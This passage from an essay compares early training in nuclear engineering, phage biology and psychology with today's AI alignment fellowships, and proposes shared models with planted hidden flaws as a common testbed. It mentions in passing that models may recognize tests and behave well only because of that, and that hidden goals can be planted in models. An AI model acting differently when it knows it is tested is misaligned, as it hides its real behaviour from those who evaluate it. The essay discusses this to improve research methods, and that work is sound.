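A credential would not have helped, because examiners would have marked candidates by the standards of the time. Someone who measured five outcomes and reported only the best one might well have passed. But having many trained people also helped psychologists find the mistake. Repeating old studies took 270 researchers, which a field of 50 could not have supplied, and most of them had learned their statistics in the system they were criticizing.

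### How alignment compares

| | Oak Ridge | Phage course | Psychology before 2015 | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared materials | Reactors and data at a few secret sites | Seven phages and one strain of bacteria | Few; many teams designed their own measures | Some shared tools and open models, but newer models soon replace them |
| Feedback from experiment | Quick and hard to misread | Usually by the next day | Quick, but often misleading | Quick for many tests, but models may recognize them |
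| Teachers | About six wartime physicists, among others, for 46 students in 1950 | 3 for 6 students in 1945 | Thousands of professors | Too few senior researchers for more than 2,000 fellows a year |
| Time | At least 14 years from the first school to an agreed curriculum | 7 years from the first course to Hershey and Chase's experiment | Decades | Unknown; employers expect junior work to change within two to five years |

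Feedback seems to matter most. At Hanford, in Washington State, an unexpected by-product suppressed the chain reaction in the first plutonium reactor. The designers had missed something important, but the loss of power made the problem obvious. A psychologist with a false result might get a publication and a promotion without anything going visibly wrong. Alignment researchers are in the same position when a model behaves well because it has recognized a test. They are closer to the phage students in hidden-goal tests, where somebody has planted the goal and knows the answer, although planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

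The early schools also had teachers who had done the work they taught. Wigner's colleagues had run reactors, and Delbrück had counted many plaques. Collins likewise found that laser builders learned only from people who had a working laser. Senior alignment researchers can teach newcomers to run good experiments on today's models, but nobody has yet built a system much more capable than people and shown that it is safe.

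The programs were small by today's standards. The Oak Ridge school taught about a thousand people in 15 years, less than half the number due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 alone. Unlike most alignment fellows, its first students had a sponsor before they arrived. These precedents support small, intensive courses for people who will have somewhere to use what they learn, but give little support to training thousands.

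Secrecy was a drawback of early nuclear engineering, and alignment research partly shares it. *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists* (Johnston, 2011) reports wartime managers' complaints that engineers had to be "told what must be done but not why", which discouraged them from thinking critically about the work. A Canadian team wrote that about 40 people were repeating what several thousand Americans had already done. AI companies also keep much of their knowledge private, so researchers elsewhere may be repeating the companies' work or teaching methods that the companies have abandoned.

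The phage treaty would be the quickest thing to copy. Alignment researchers could agree to test new methods on the same five or six models, including some with known hidden flaws, and keep permanent copies so people could repeat the experiments years later. They would need models that anyone can download, since a company can withdraw a model it runs itself. Teams with rival theories could all take part, as the phage researchers did, and newcomers could learn on the same models.

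Such an agreement would have three risks. Phage results turned out to apply widely because other organisms also store their genes in DNA, but a method that works on six of today's models may fail on next year's. Researchers might also avoid models that are awkward to study, as phage researchers avoided difficult viruses. And if the shared tests were flawed, every team would get the same wrong answer and might take the matching results as confirmation. Some researchers should therefore keep working on other models, and somebody should regularly pay for a replication project like psychology's, preferably before thousands of people have learned the methods it tests.
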